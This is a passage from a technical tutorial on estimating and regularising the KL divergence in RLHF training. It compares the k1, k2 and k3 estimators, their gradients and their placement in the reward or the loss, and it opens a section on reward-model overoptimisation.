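The responses have to come from the current policy, because the KL divergence is defined as an average over that policy's own samples. If an older version generated them, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) weights each response by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. The sampling settings also have to match those used to compute log-probabilities. A developer who samples at a temperature of 0.7 but computes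 log-probabilities at a temperature of 1 is averaging over one distribution and taking ratios for another.

Unlabelled prompts cannot show whether the true reward rose. In the example with two responses, the policies (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a divergence of 0.368 nats from the even reference. If people prefer A, the first policy is better than the reference and the second is worse, but no number of unlabelled prompts can show this. Scoring the responses with the reward model adds only the proxy reward, whose errors are the reason for the penalty.

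In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared policies trained on their own fresh responses with policies trained on a fixed dataset. At the same divergence, the policies trained on fresh responses were generally better. To compare their quality, the team needed a separate 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human raters.

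### k1, k2 and k3

Three formulas for turning a sampled response into an estimate are in common use, all from a 2020 note by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. Write δ for the reference's probability of the response divided by the policy's. Then

$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

k1 is the log-ratio itself. For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), the formulas give:

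| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the sample is A (probability 0.9) | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| Value if the sample is B (probability 0.1) | −1.609 | 1.295 | 2.391 |
| Mean | 0.368 | 0.285 | 0.368 |
| Variance | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

The true divergence is 0.368 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is too low by almost a quarter. More samples would not correct this bias, but it shrinks as the two models get closer. For a policy of (0.6, 0.4), the mean of k2 is 0.0199 and the true divergence is 0.0201.

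k1 can be negative for a single response or a small batch, although a divergence never is. k3 avoids this by adding δ − 1 to k1. Since log δ is never greater than δ − 1, k3 is never negative. Multiplying each response's policy probability by δ gives its reference probability, and the reference probabilities add up to 1, so δ averages 1 over the policy's samples and the added term doesn't change the mean.

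Statisticians call such a term a control variate. Its average is known, and it tends to move in the opposite direction to the quantity of interest, so adding it cancels some of the noise. With the policy at (0.6, 0.4), the variance of k3 is about 1,300 times smaller than that of k1. At (0.9, 0.1) this advantage is gone, and at (0.99, 0.01) the variance of k3 is about 20, compared with 0.21 for k1.

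The k3 average can be badly wrong when the policy has almost stopped producing some responses. At (0.99, 0.01), B has a δ of 50, which makes its k3 equal to 45. A batch of 50 samples contains no B 60% of the time, and the k3 average is then 0.19, while the true divergence is 0.64. The k1 average in the same batch is 0.68. The k3 average can therefore stay steady but far too low until a rare sample makes it far too high.

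### The case against k3 as a measurement

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) disputes k3's reputation as a strictly better estimator, partly because k3 is unbiased only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. If the policy stops producing B, k1 gives the true divergence, 0.693 nats, for every sample. k3 gives 0.193 for every sample, so its variance is zero and doesn't reveal the error. Language models meet the condition in exact arithmetic because they assign every token some probability, but a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens breaks it.

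Their other objection is that k3's variance can be infinite even when the divergence is small. For two Gaussian distributions, k3 has finite variance only if the sampling distribution's variance is more than half the reference's. Liu and colleagues tested a case that fails this condition, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the sampling distribution and 1 for the reference. The true divergence was 1.134 nats. In four runs of 10,000 samples, the k1 average was between 1.126 and 1.135, while the k3 average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. This matters for fine-tuning because a policy in training often becomes narrower than its reference.

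Amini and colleagues found the same problem in a language model. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, then generated 4,000 continuations for each of 512 short prompts. Using one continuation per prompt, they got these results:

| Estimator | Mean (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| k1 with the best-fitting multiple of δ − 1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
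| Sum over the vocabulary | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The standard deviations look small for single samples, presumably because they describe the average over all 512 prompts. If so, the log-ratio of one continuation typically varies by about 3.6 nats. k3 was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the tuned model still occasionally wrote a negative review to which the original model assigned a much higher probability. Using the best multiple of the control variate, chosen from 1,000 samples, did not visibly improve on k1.

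These results are for k3 applied to a whole response. Training code usually applies it to each token and adds up the results, which is much safer. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each 1.1 times as likely under the reference as under the policy. The ratio for the whole response is about 13,800, and k3 is about the same. Adding up k3 over the tokens gives only 0.47. The sum still has the right mean, because each token's k3 is an unbiased estimate of the divergence at that position. But a single token can still produce a huge value if the policy gives it a far lower probability than the reference does.

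For monitoring a run, k1 averaged over a large batch is a sensible default, and an occasional negative estimate is harmless. Whether k1, k2 or k3 makes a good training loss depends instead on their gradients.

### Summing over the whole vocabulary

k1 uses only the token that the policy happened to choose at each position. But to choose it, the model computed a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the reference does the same when it processes the response. Amini and colleagues use all of these probabilities. At each position of a sampled response they compute the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, and then they add up the positions:

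$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that position. This is an application of Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard technique in statistics that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Here, what is known is the text so far. The mean stays the same, and the result is never negative because each position contributes a true divergence. The remaining randomness is in which text the policy wrote.

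For single-token responses, such as A and B, the sum gives 0.368 every time. In the film-review experiment, it reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would with k1.

Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that the variance of the sum over the vocabulary never exceeds that of k1. This is true of each position alone but not of the total, because their proof treats the positions of a response as independent draws. Suppose the first token is A or B, with the same probabilities as before. After A, the two models behave identically. After B, the policy always writes C, which the reference writes one time in nine. Every response is then exactly 1.8 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, so k1 always gives the correct value, 0.588. The sum over the vocabulary gives 0.368 for responses that begin with A and 2.565 for those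 that begin with B. Its mean is also 0.588, but its variance is 0.43.

The policy in this counterexample is the reference restricted to some of its responses. With a verifiable reward and a small β, that is also the optimal policy, so k1 may do unusually well there. In ordinary cases the vocabulary sum is probably the steadier choice, as it was in the experiment.

The additional arithmetic is minor next to running the models. The main constraint is memory, and *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), a study of more efficient RLHF training, gives memory as the reason earlier work relied on sampled tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, one model's log-probabilities for a 1,000-token response take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Code can process the response in pieces to avoid storing them all at once.

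Amini and colleagues also derived a version of the vocabulary sum for the gradient and trained with it. In all five repeated runs, it reached high reward at moderate divergence, whereas runs with the sampled version differed widely. They then trained 18 models with each version, using β from 0.01 to 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the vocabulary sum, as were 95% of those below 5 nats. The result comes from one small model and one easy task, but it suggests that some of the instability of RLHF is due to estimation noise.

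### A measurement with 256 prompts

Tang and colleagues had measured divergence with the vocabulary sum a year earlier but did not analyse its variance. They drew 256 prompts from the training set and had the policy write one response to each. They computed the exact divergence between the policy and the supervised model at every position, summed it over positions, and averaged the sums over the 256 responses. (The definition in the paper inverts the ratio, which would make every divergence zero or negative, but the procedure in the appendix is correct.) For a larger model they used only 32 prompts, to save computation.

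Sampling one response per prompt is a good use of a limited number of samples. The error in the estimate comes from both the randomness of the responses and the choice of prompts. Adding a new prompt reduces both sources of error, while adding a second response to an old prompt reduces only the first. If single-response estimates vary across the dataset with a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average over 256 prompts has a standard error of 0.6 nats. Over 32 prompts the standard error is 1.8 nats, so we could mistake a run at 8 nats for one at 10.

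The measured divergence also depends on the prompts. The divergence in the training objective is an average over the training prompts, and the policy may have moved more or less on other kinds of request. Prompts that call for long answers also raise the total. Two teams that report 10 nats on different prompt sets may therefore have policies that moved by different amounts. Comparisons between runs should use the same prompts and the same length limit.

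An average can hide a few prompts with very large divergences, and a small sample may miss them. If they make up 1% of the dataset, a random sample of 32 prompts has a 72% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 256 has an 8% chance. A reward model's mistakes are most likely to have made the policy behave strangely on these prompts, so the highest few percent of divergences are worth reporting alongside the mean.

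Divergence also varies within a response. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics with verifiable rewards, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed log 2. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions in a model trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% in another trained under tighter constraints. The largest changes tended to come near the start of a response, with a smaller rise near the end.

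Those few positions account for most of the gain. When the original model wrote the solutions but a small fraction of its tokens were replaced with the trained model's, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the improvement. A low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy behaves like its reference. If ten positions in a 500-token response have a divergence of 1 nat each and the rest have none, the average is 0.02 nats per token.

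### Unlabelled data as part of training

Some methods use unlabelled data for the part of the objective that needs no labels. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) trained policies to make rejected outputs less likely. Rejections alone don't indicate what a policy should do instead, so the method depends on a penalty that keeps the policy close to its reference. For language models, the team computed this penalty by summing over the vocabulary.

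In one robotics experiment, researchers had recordings of the reference policy's behaviour but not its probabilities, so they estimated the KL penalty from all 140,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm stacking objects. They labelled actions as accepted or rejected only in the first 40,000 episodes. Imitating the full dataset earned an average reward of 24. Also learning from the rejected actions raised this to 77, and adding the accepted actions raised it to 93.

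This works because their penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), the opposite direction from RLHF's. It averages over the reference's behaviour, and it splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi]$$

The reference's probabilities appear only in the first part, which training does not change. The second part needs only the recorded actions and the policy's probabilities. The recordings are therefore enough to keep the policy close to the reference, but not to measure the divergence in nats. They must include the reference's actions, so prompts alone are not sufficient. The RLHF direction can use prompts without recorded responses, because the policy generates the responses, but it does require the reference's probabilities.

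Unlabelled prompts have a formal role in an algorithm called χ²-RLHF, from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It takes two datasets. One has $n$ labelled comparisons and is used to fit the reward model. The other has $m$ prompts with no labels, over which the algorithm averages the learned reward and the penalty while it optimises the policy. The penalty is a stricter relative of KL, with guarantees of its own, but the division of the error is what matters here. With a well-chosen coefficient, the policy's shortfall in true reward against a chosen competitor is, up to a constant, at most

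$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{m}} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is the error from imperfect optimisation. The factor $a$ grows with the range of the reward, the number of candidate reward functions, and how poorly the labelled responses cover those the competitor would give. The factor $b$ depends on the range of the reward and the number of candidate policies.

More prompts shrink only the middle term. Suppose the first two terms are 0.1 each. A hundred times as many prompts would reduce the middle term to 0.01 and the sum of the two from 0.2 to 0.11, but no number of prompts could bring that sum below 0.1. Unlabelled prompts give a more accurate average of the learned reward and the penalty, but they contain no information about where the learned reward is wrong. Since prompts cost much less than preference labels, it makes sense to collect enough of them to make the middle term negligible.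 After that, only more or better-placed labels will help.

### Predicting the divergence before training

Because the optimal policy is a reweighted version of the reference, a developer can estimate its divergence for any β without training it. For each prompt, the reference generates $N$ responses and the reward model scores them as $r_1, \dots, r_N$. No human has to label anything. Each response then gets a weight in proportion to the exponential of its reward over β:

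$$w_j = \frac{e^{r_j/\beta}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{r_k/\beta}}$$

The weights represent the optimal policy, restricted to these $N$ responses. The same responses with equal weights of 1/N represent the reference. The divergence between the two is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \log \frac{w_j}{1/N} = \log N - H(w)$$

where $H(w)$ is the entropy of the weights. Averaging this over prompts gives one point on the curve. Changing β only changes the weights, so a single set of scored responses gives the whole curve.

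Suppose 64 samples split evenly between A and B. At β = 0.455, the 32 copies of A have a total weight of 0.9 and the 32 copies of B have a total weight of 0.1. The formula then gives 0.368 nats, which is the correct value.

The same samples can turn a budget into a coefficient. Because the highest penalised reward on a prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the highest reward within a budget of Δ nats is

$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \Big\{ \beta\Delta + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z(x)\big] \Big\}$$

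and the minimising β is the one that matches the budget. The expression in braces is the dual function of the constrained problem. To estimate it, a developer replaces $Z(x)$ with the average of $e^{r_j/\beta}$ over the scored responses. Finding the minimum is then a search over one number and takes a fraction of a second.

The estimate can never exceed log N, because entropy is never negative. With N = 64 responses per prompt, the limit is 4.2 nats, whatever the true divergence. The estimate reaches this limit when β is so small that one response has all the weight, which amounts to best-of-64 sampling. Using more prompts makes the average less noisy but does not raise the limit, since it applies to each prompt separately. Raising it to 12.5 nats would require about 270,000 responses per prompt.

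In practice the estimate becomes unreliable well below log N. If rewards are Gaussian, the effective number of samples is about $N e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. With 64 samples, that is 23 at a true divergence of 0.5 nats and barely more than one at 2 nats. A developer can check the effective number by computing $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, which is 64 when the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. Values near 1 mean that the estimate depends almost entirely on which response happened to score highest.

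The problem is clearest with verifiable rewards. If the reference solves a problem half the time, 64 samples are enough, because the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats. But if it solves the problem once in a thousand tries, 64 samples contain no correct answer 94% of the time. All the rewards are then equal, so the predicted divergence is zero at every β, although the true upper limit is 6.9 nats.

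Fitting a Gaussian to the scores and using $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ avoids the log N limit but assumes the shape of the unsampled tail. A run may also stop short of the optimal policy, so the prediction is most useful at low divergences and for comparisons, such as finding how much to change β after replacing the reward model. Once training starts, the developer can measure the divergence directly from the policy's own responses, and the log N limit no longer applies.

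## Turning the estimate into a training gradient

To limit the divergence during training, a developer needs its gradient, which shows how to change the policy's weights to reduce the divergence. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) showed that having the training software differentiate an unbiased estimate of the divergence usually produces the wrong gradient. They pointed out this mistake in open-source libraries, including TRL, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

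### The missing term

The policy's weights affect the average of an estimate $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for a given response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. The average is a sum of $\pi(y \mid x)\,k(y)$ over responses, so the product rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

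Training code usually computes only one of these terms. If the penalty is in the reward, the code treats $k$ as a fixed number, like any other reward, and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi$, which gives the second term. If the penalty is in the loss, the code differentiates $k$ but treats the sampled text as fixed, which gives the first term. Lambert notes that PPO traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss.

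Leaving a term out of the gradient does no harm if that term averages zero. Probabilities always add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's samples, which makes the missing term average zero for some estimates.

Take the policy (0.9, 0.1) with the even reference, and let its only weight be the log-odds of A. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. Liu and colleagues show that every version of the penalty amounts to multiplying $\nabla\log\pi$ by some number, so the versions are easy to compare:

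| Version | Multiplier for A | Multiplier for B | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.143 | 2.391 | −0.202 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.444 | −4 | 0.400 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.198 |

The true gradient is 0.198. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient lowers the odds of A and brings the policy back towards the reference.

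**k1 in the reward** is correct. The term it omits is the average of $\nabla\log\pi$, which is zero.

**k1 in the loss** keeps only that zero term. The reference's probabilities drop out when the loss is differentiated, so nothing pulls the policy towards the reference. The effect is the same as subtracting β from every reward, which changes no preference between responses but makes the gradient noisier. Raising β to keep the policy closer to the reference only adds more noise. When Tang and Munos tried to minimise the divergence this way in a toy problem with 100 possible responses, it rose, probably because the weights were drifting at random.

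Putting **k3 in the reward** gives a gradient with the wrong sign in this example. k3 is largest for responses that the policy produces far less often than the reference does. Using it as a penalty therefore lowers the reward for B when B is already too rare, which makes B rarer still. When the reference gives two responses equal probability, the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference whenever the two differ, even though k3's average is exactly the KL divergence.

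**k3 in the loss** has the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of the intended KL(π ‖ π_ref). This still pulls the policy back toward the reference, but with a different force. Tang and Munos show that the estimate $k_1 + \lambda(\delta - 1)$ has the right mean for any λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of KL(π_ref ‖ π). All of the pull therefore comes from the $\lambda(\delta - 1)$ term, which was added only to reduce noise in the measurement. They call this a bug rather than a design choice.

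**k2 in the loss** has exactly the right gradient, although k2 itself underestimates the divergence. For each sample, differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi$, which is the same gradient as k1 in the reward. Liu and colleagues say they were the first to prove this, though Tang and Munos had derived it four months earlier. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) logs k3's value but trains on k2's gradient.

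Putting an estimate in both places restores both terms. For k3 in the example, −0.202 and 0.400 add up to 0.198.

### What a token-level loss overlooks

So far we have treated a response as a single choice. In a real response, each token also affects the divergence at every later position, because it changes the text that the two models continue from. A penalty in the reward can account for this by multiplying each token's gradient by the log-ratio of the whole response. The log-ratios of earlier tokens average out, so dropping them reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. A loss that adds up separate estimates for each token omits the effect on later positions.

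In the earlier example where A and B were first tokens, the policy and the reference behave identically after A, but after B the policy always writes C, which the reference writes one time in nine. If the continuations stay fixed, the current first-token probabilities already minimise the total divergence, at 0.588 nats, so the correct gradient for the first token is zero. Even with k2, a token-level loss gives a gradient of 0.198, which shifts probability towards B and raises the total. If A and B were equally likely, the total would be 1.10 nats.

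When k3 is used in the loss, its gradient at each position is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the next token. But the preceding text comes from the policy, whereas a true KL(π_ref ‖ π) would use text from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't even a partial gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

### Tests on language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared the four placements of k1 and k3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with a verifiable reward for the final answer. They sampled every response from the current policy and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

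With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable in both models, except that Qwen at β = 0.05 was stable and performed about as well as without a penalty. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of Qwen at 0.1.) Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and in both cases a lower β gave higher accuracy.

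Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on a wider set of tests. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward did better with both models:

| Model | Relative gain on mathematics | Relative gain outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

For Qwen, the tests outside mathematics were college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that an unbiased gradient improves performance on unfamiliar tasks. The Qwen results suggest this, but the Llama results show the reverse pattern, so it is safer to conclude that an unbiased gradient helps in general than that it especially helps generalisation.

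The comparison is also confounded because it holds β fixed, and the same β doesn't keep the policy equally close to the reference in the two versions. A lower β helped in both, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it constrained the policy less. During training, Qwen's KL(π_ref ‖ π) was lower with k3 in the loss. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because that is the divergence k3 in the loss reduces. Shah and colleagues say their measurements do not account for the gap.

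A shorter experiment with β = 0.1 and 150 training steps also tested each estimator in both the reward and the loss. All three versions with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. k1 in the reward alone was best on mathematics, and k3 in both places was best outside mathematics. This is better evidence for the theory, because the same k3 formula improved once the missing gradient term was restored.

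Tang and Munos had instead plotted reward against measured divergence. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH prompts with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. They suspect the policy had not moved far from the reference. Near the reference, the two directions of KL are almost equal. For example, they are 0.0201 and 0.0204 nats for a policy of (0.6, 0.4) and a reference of (0.5, 0.5).

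The difference was clear at large divergences. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the KL divergence between them. A token-level loss with the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting k3 in the loss made little progress. Accounting for later tokens reduced it faster. The choice of gradient therefore probably matters most in long runs with a weak penalty.

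The evidence for k2 in the loss comes from smaller experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model at β = 0.5 and found that k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, and that reward varied less. In their runs, training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, so k1's noise does not always cause instability.

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, studied models that fill in masked tokens in any order. These models have no convenient token-by-token probabilities, so the team applied each estimator to an approximate log-probability of the whole response. On Sudoku puzzles, k1 made some progress and then collapsed, k3 stayed at a low reward, and k2 trained stably to the highest reward. k3's low reward is unsurprising because k3 exponentiates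 a difference in log-probabilities that grows with the length of the response.

### When an older copy wrote the responses

The gradients above assume that the current policy generated the responses, but often an older version did. PPO takes several steps on each batch, and asynchronous systems keep generating text with an older copy of the model while training continues. An average over the older model's responses must then be corrected with the importance weight $w = \pi / \pi_{\text{old}}$.

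A penalty in the reward usually gets this weight automatically, because PPO already multiplies each advantage by that ratio. A penalty in the loss does not. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO omits the weight, and they proposed multiplying k3 by it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses the same correction in the model described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025):

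$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_t = w_t\,\big(\delta_t - 1 - \log\delta_t\big)$$

where $w_t$ and $\delta_t$ are the ratios for a single token. The weight does more than adjust for old data. It depends on the current policy, so the software differentiates it too, and this supplies the missing term:

$$\nabla\,(w_t k_3) = w_t\big(k_3 + 1 - \delta_t\big)\nabla\log\pi = -\,w_t \log\delta_t\;\nabla\log\pi$$

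The result is k1's multiplier times the importance weight $w_t$. Multiplying by $w_t$ corrects the gradient even on fresh responses, where $w_t$ equals 1.

DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens that the policy now gives a much lower probability than the reference does. If a sampled token has a probability of 0.5 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, k3 in the loss multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by −499, while the corrected version multiplies it by −6.2 on fresh data. According to DeepSeek, the large multipliers make updates noisy, gradually degrade sample quality and destabilise training.

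DeepSeek calls the corrected gradient unbiased, but this is true only for each token given the text before it, not for the divergence of a whole response. The correction ignores later positions and does not reweight the preceding text, which also came from the old policy. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that an unbiased correction needs the product of the ratios up to each token. These products quickly become unmanageable. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the old one, the weight is about 21,000. Developers therefore accept some bias to avoid extreme weights.

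In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous experiments, all four placements had biased gradients, but the same two, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, remained stable. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 with β = 0.005. Training was unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty. A run with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH showed the same pattern, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test. Because the reward was a mechanical check, the penalty seems to have helped by keeping updates on stale data from destabilising the policy, rather than by guarding against a faulty reward.

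### Measuring from the policy that wrote the responses

If stale data is the problem, one option is to measure the divergence from the policy that produced the data. In September 2026, Zhang proposed such a method, KL-regularised policy optimisation (KLPO), for training agents whose tasks take minutes and finish at unpredictable times. These systems always have two policies, the one being trained and the older one, which Zhang calls the sampler, that generated the text. Their probabilities can differ even when their weights are the same, because text-generation software and training software use different numerical shortcuts.

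Write μ for the sampler. With μ as the reference, the optimal policy is μ reweighted by the exponential of reward over β. Taking logs gives an equation that holds for every response:

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. KLPO fits this equation by least squares on the sampler's own responses. Let $d$ be the left side, computed with the current policy, minus the right. The gradient of the squared error is then the average of $d\,\nabla\log\pi$ over those responses. The ordinary penalised objective has the same gradient except for an additional factor of π/μ in each sample, which is the importance weight. KLPO omits that factor, so it has no extreme weights to clip. If the model can represent the optimal policy exactly, both objectives lead to it. If it can't, they may settle on different policies.

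The constant is hard to compute directly because it depends on the rewards of all possible responses. Zhang replaces it with the value that best fits the sampler's responses, which is their mean reward plus β times KL(μ ‖ π). Estimating this value for whole responses takes several samples per prompt. A token-level version needs only one sample, without a second network to predict rewards or a separate reference model.

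KLPO penalises divergence from the sampler, a recent copy of the policy, rather than from the supervised model. The sampler changes as training proceeds, so the small changes permitted in each round can add up. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the result becomes the next sampler. Ten rounds at β = 1 then reweight the original policy by $e^{10r}$, exactly as a single optimisation at β = 0.1 with a fixed reference would. The method stabilises learning from old data, but without a fixed reference it does not limit the total divergence.

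A penalty towards the sampler can still matter a great deal. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used one, with β = 0.04, in GRPO runs that trained models from scratch and had no supervised model to use as the reference. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the only reward came at the end of a task.

### The same β can mean different constraints

Even with the same rewards and the same fixed reference, the value of β doesn't determine the constraint until the implementation is known. With k1 in the loss there is no constraint at any β. With k3 in the loss, the optimal policy for a single choice is

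$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For responses A and B, with rewards of 1 and 0, the two stable versions have these optima:

| β | k1 in the reward | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.455 | A 90% of the time, 0.37 nats | A 82% of the time, 0.22 nats |
| 0.1 | A 99.995% of the time, 0.69 nats | A 95% of the time, 0.50 nats |

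Both columns give the divergence in the usual RLHF direction. At β = 0.1, the policy trained with k3 in the loss still generates B about a thousand times as often as the other policy.

For strange text, k3 in the loss is a much looser constraint than k1 in the reward, even though the preceding point makes it look tighter. Suppose a bizarre response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, and every ordinary response has the same reward. For the optimal policy to write the bizarre response 10% of the time, that response's reward must be 11.6β higher than the ordinary reward with k1 in the reward, but only 1.1β higher with k3 in the loss. At β = 0.1, 1.1β is 0.11 points, a gap at which a reward model predicts that people would prefer the bizarre response only 53% of the time.

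The multipliers explain the difference. As Liu and colleagues emphasise, k3's multiplier in the loss is $1 - \delta$, which can never exceed 1, while the log-ratio keeps growing as a response becomes more over-represented. When the policy writes a response a thousand times as often as the reference does, k3's multiplier is 0.999 and the log-ratio is 6.9. Under k3 in the loss, a response whose reward is more than β above the policy's average therefore keeps gaining probability, however improbable it is under the reference. No conversion factor can make the two values of β equivalent, because k3 in the loss penalises dropping ordinary responses more heavily, while the log-ratio penalises adding strange ones more heavily.

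GRPO's normalisation divides only the reward, so the effective β changes from prompt to prompt. If the code instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing, the division scales both equally and the effective β stays the same. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend combining the reward and the penalty before any normalisation.

A developer who copies β from another project therefore also needs to copy the estimator, its placement and the normalisation. If any of these changes, it is better to start by retuning β until the measured divergence, in nats on the same prompts, matches the old run. Even with the same total, the new policy may diverge from the reference on different responses, so the prompts with the largest divergences need checking again.

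## How true quality changes as divergence grows

A developer who can measure the divergence and limit it still has to decide how much to allow. The proxy reward can't settle this because of overoptimisation, which is training past the point at which a rising proxy reward brings a falling true reward. Two other failures also leave a worse model, but they look different in the measurements:

| Failure | Proxy reward on training prompts | Proxy reward on new prompts | True reward |
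|---|---|---|---|
| Overoptimisation | Rises | Rises | Rises, then falls |
| Overfitting to the training prompts | Rises | Stalls or falls | Stalls or falls on new prompts |
| Unstable training | Swings or collapses | Swings or collapses | Usually falls too |

Testing on held-out prompts therefore reveals overfitting but not overoptimisation. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls overoptimisation a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. The collapse that Shah and colleagues saw with k3 in the reward was instability rather than overoptimisation, since their reward checked answers mechanically. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also distinguish overoptimisation from the loss of quality when users' prompts differ from the training prompts.

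To detect overoptimisation, a developer needs a measure of quality that training did not optimise. Bai and colleagues made one in 2022, as Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization*. They split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score stopped carrying over to the other's. This test can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both models share.

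### The founding experiment

Measuring the true reward throughout many training runs would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

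The gold reward rose and then fell. To describe the curves, the team used the square root of the divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and fitted one formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, with the gold reward scaled to a variance of 1. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the penalty coefficient.) The gold reward starts to fall sooner when b is larger.

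Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning it is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

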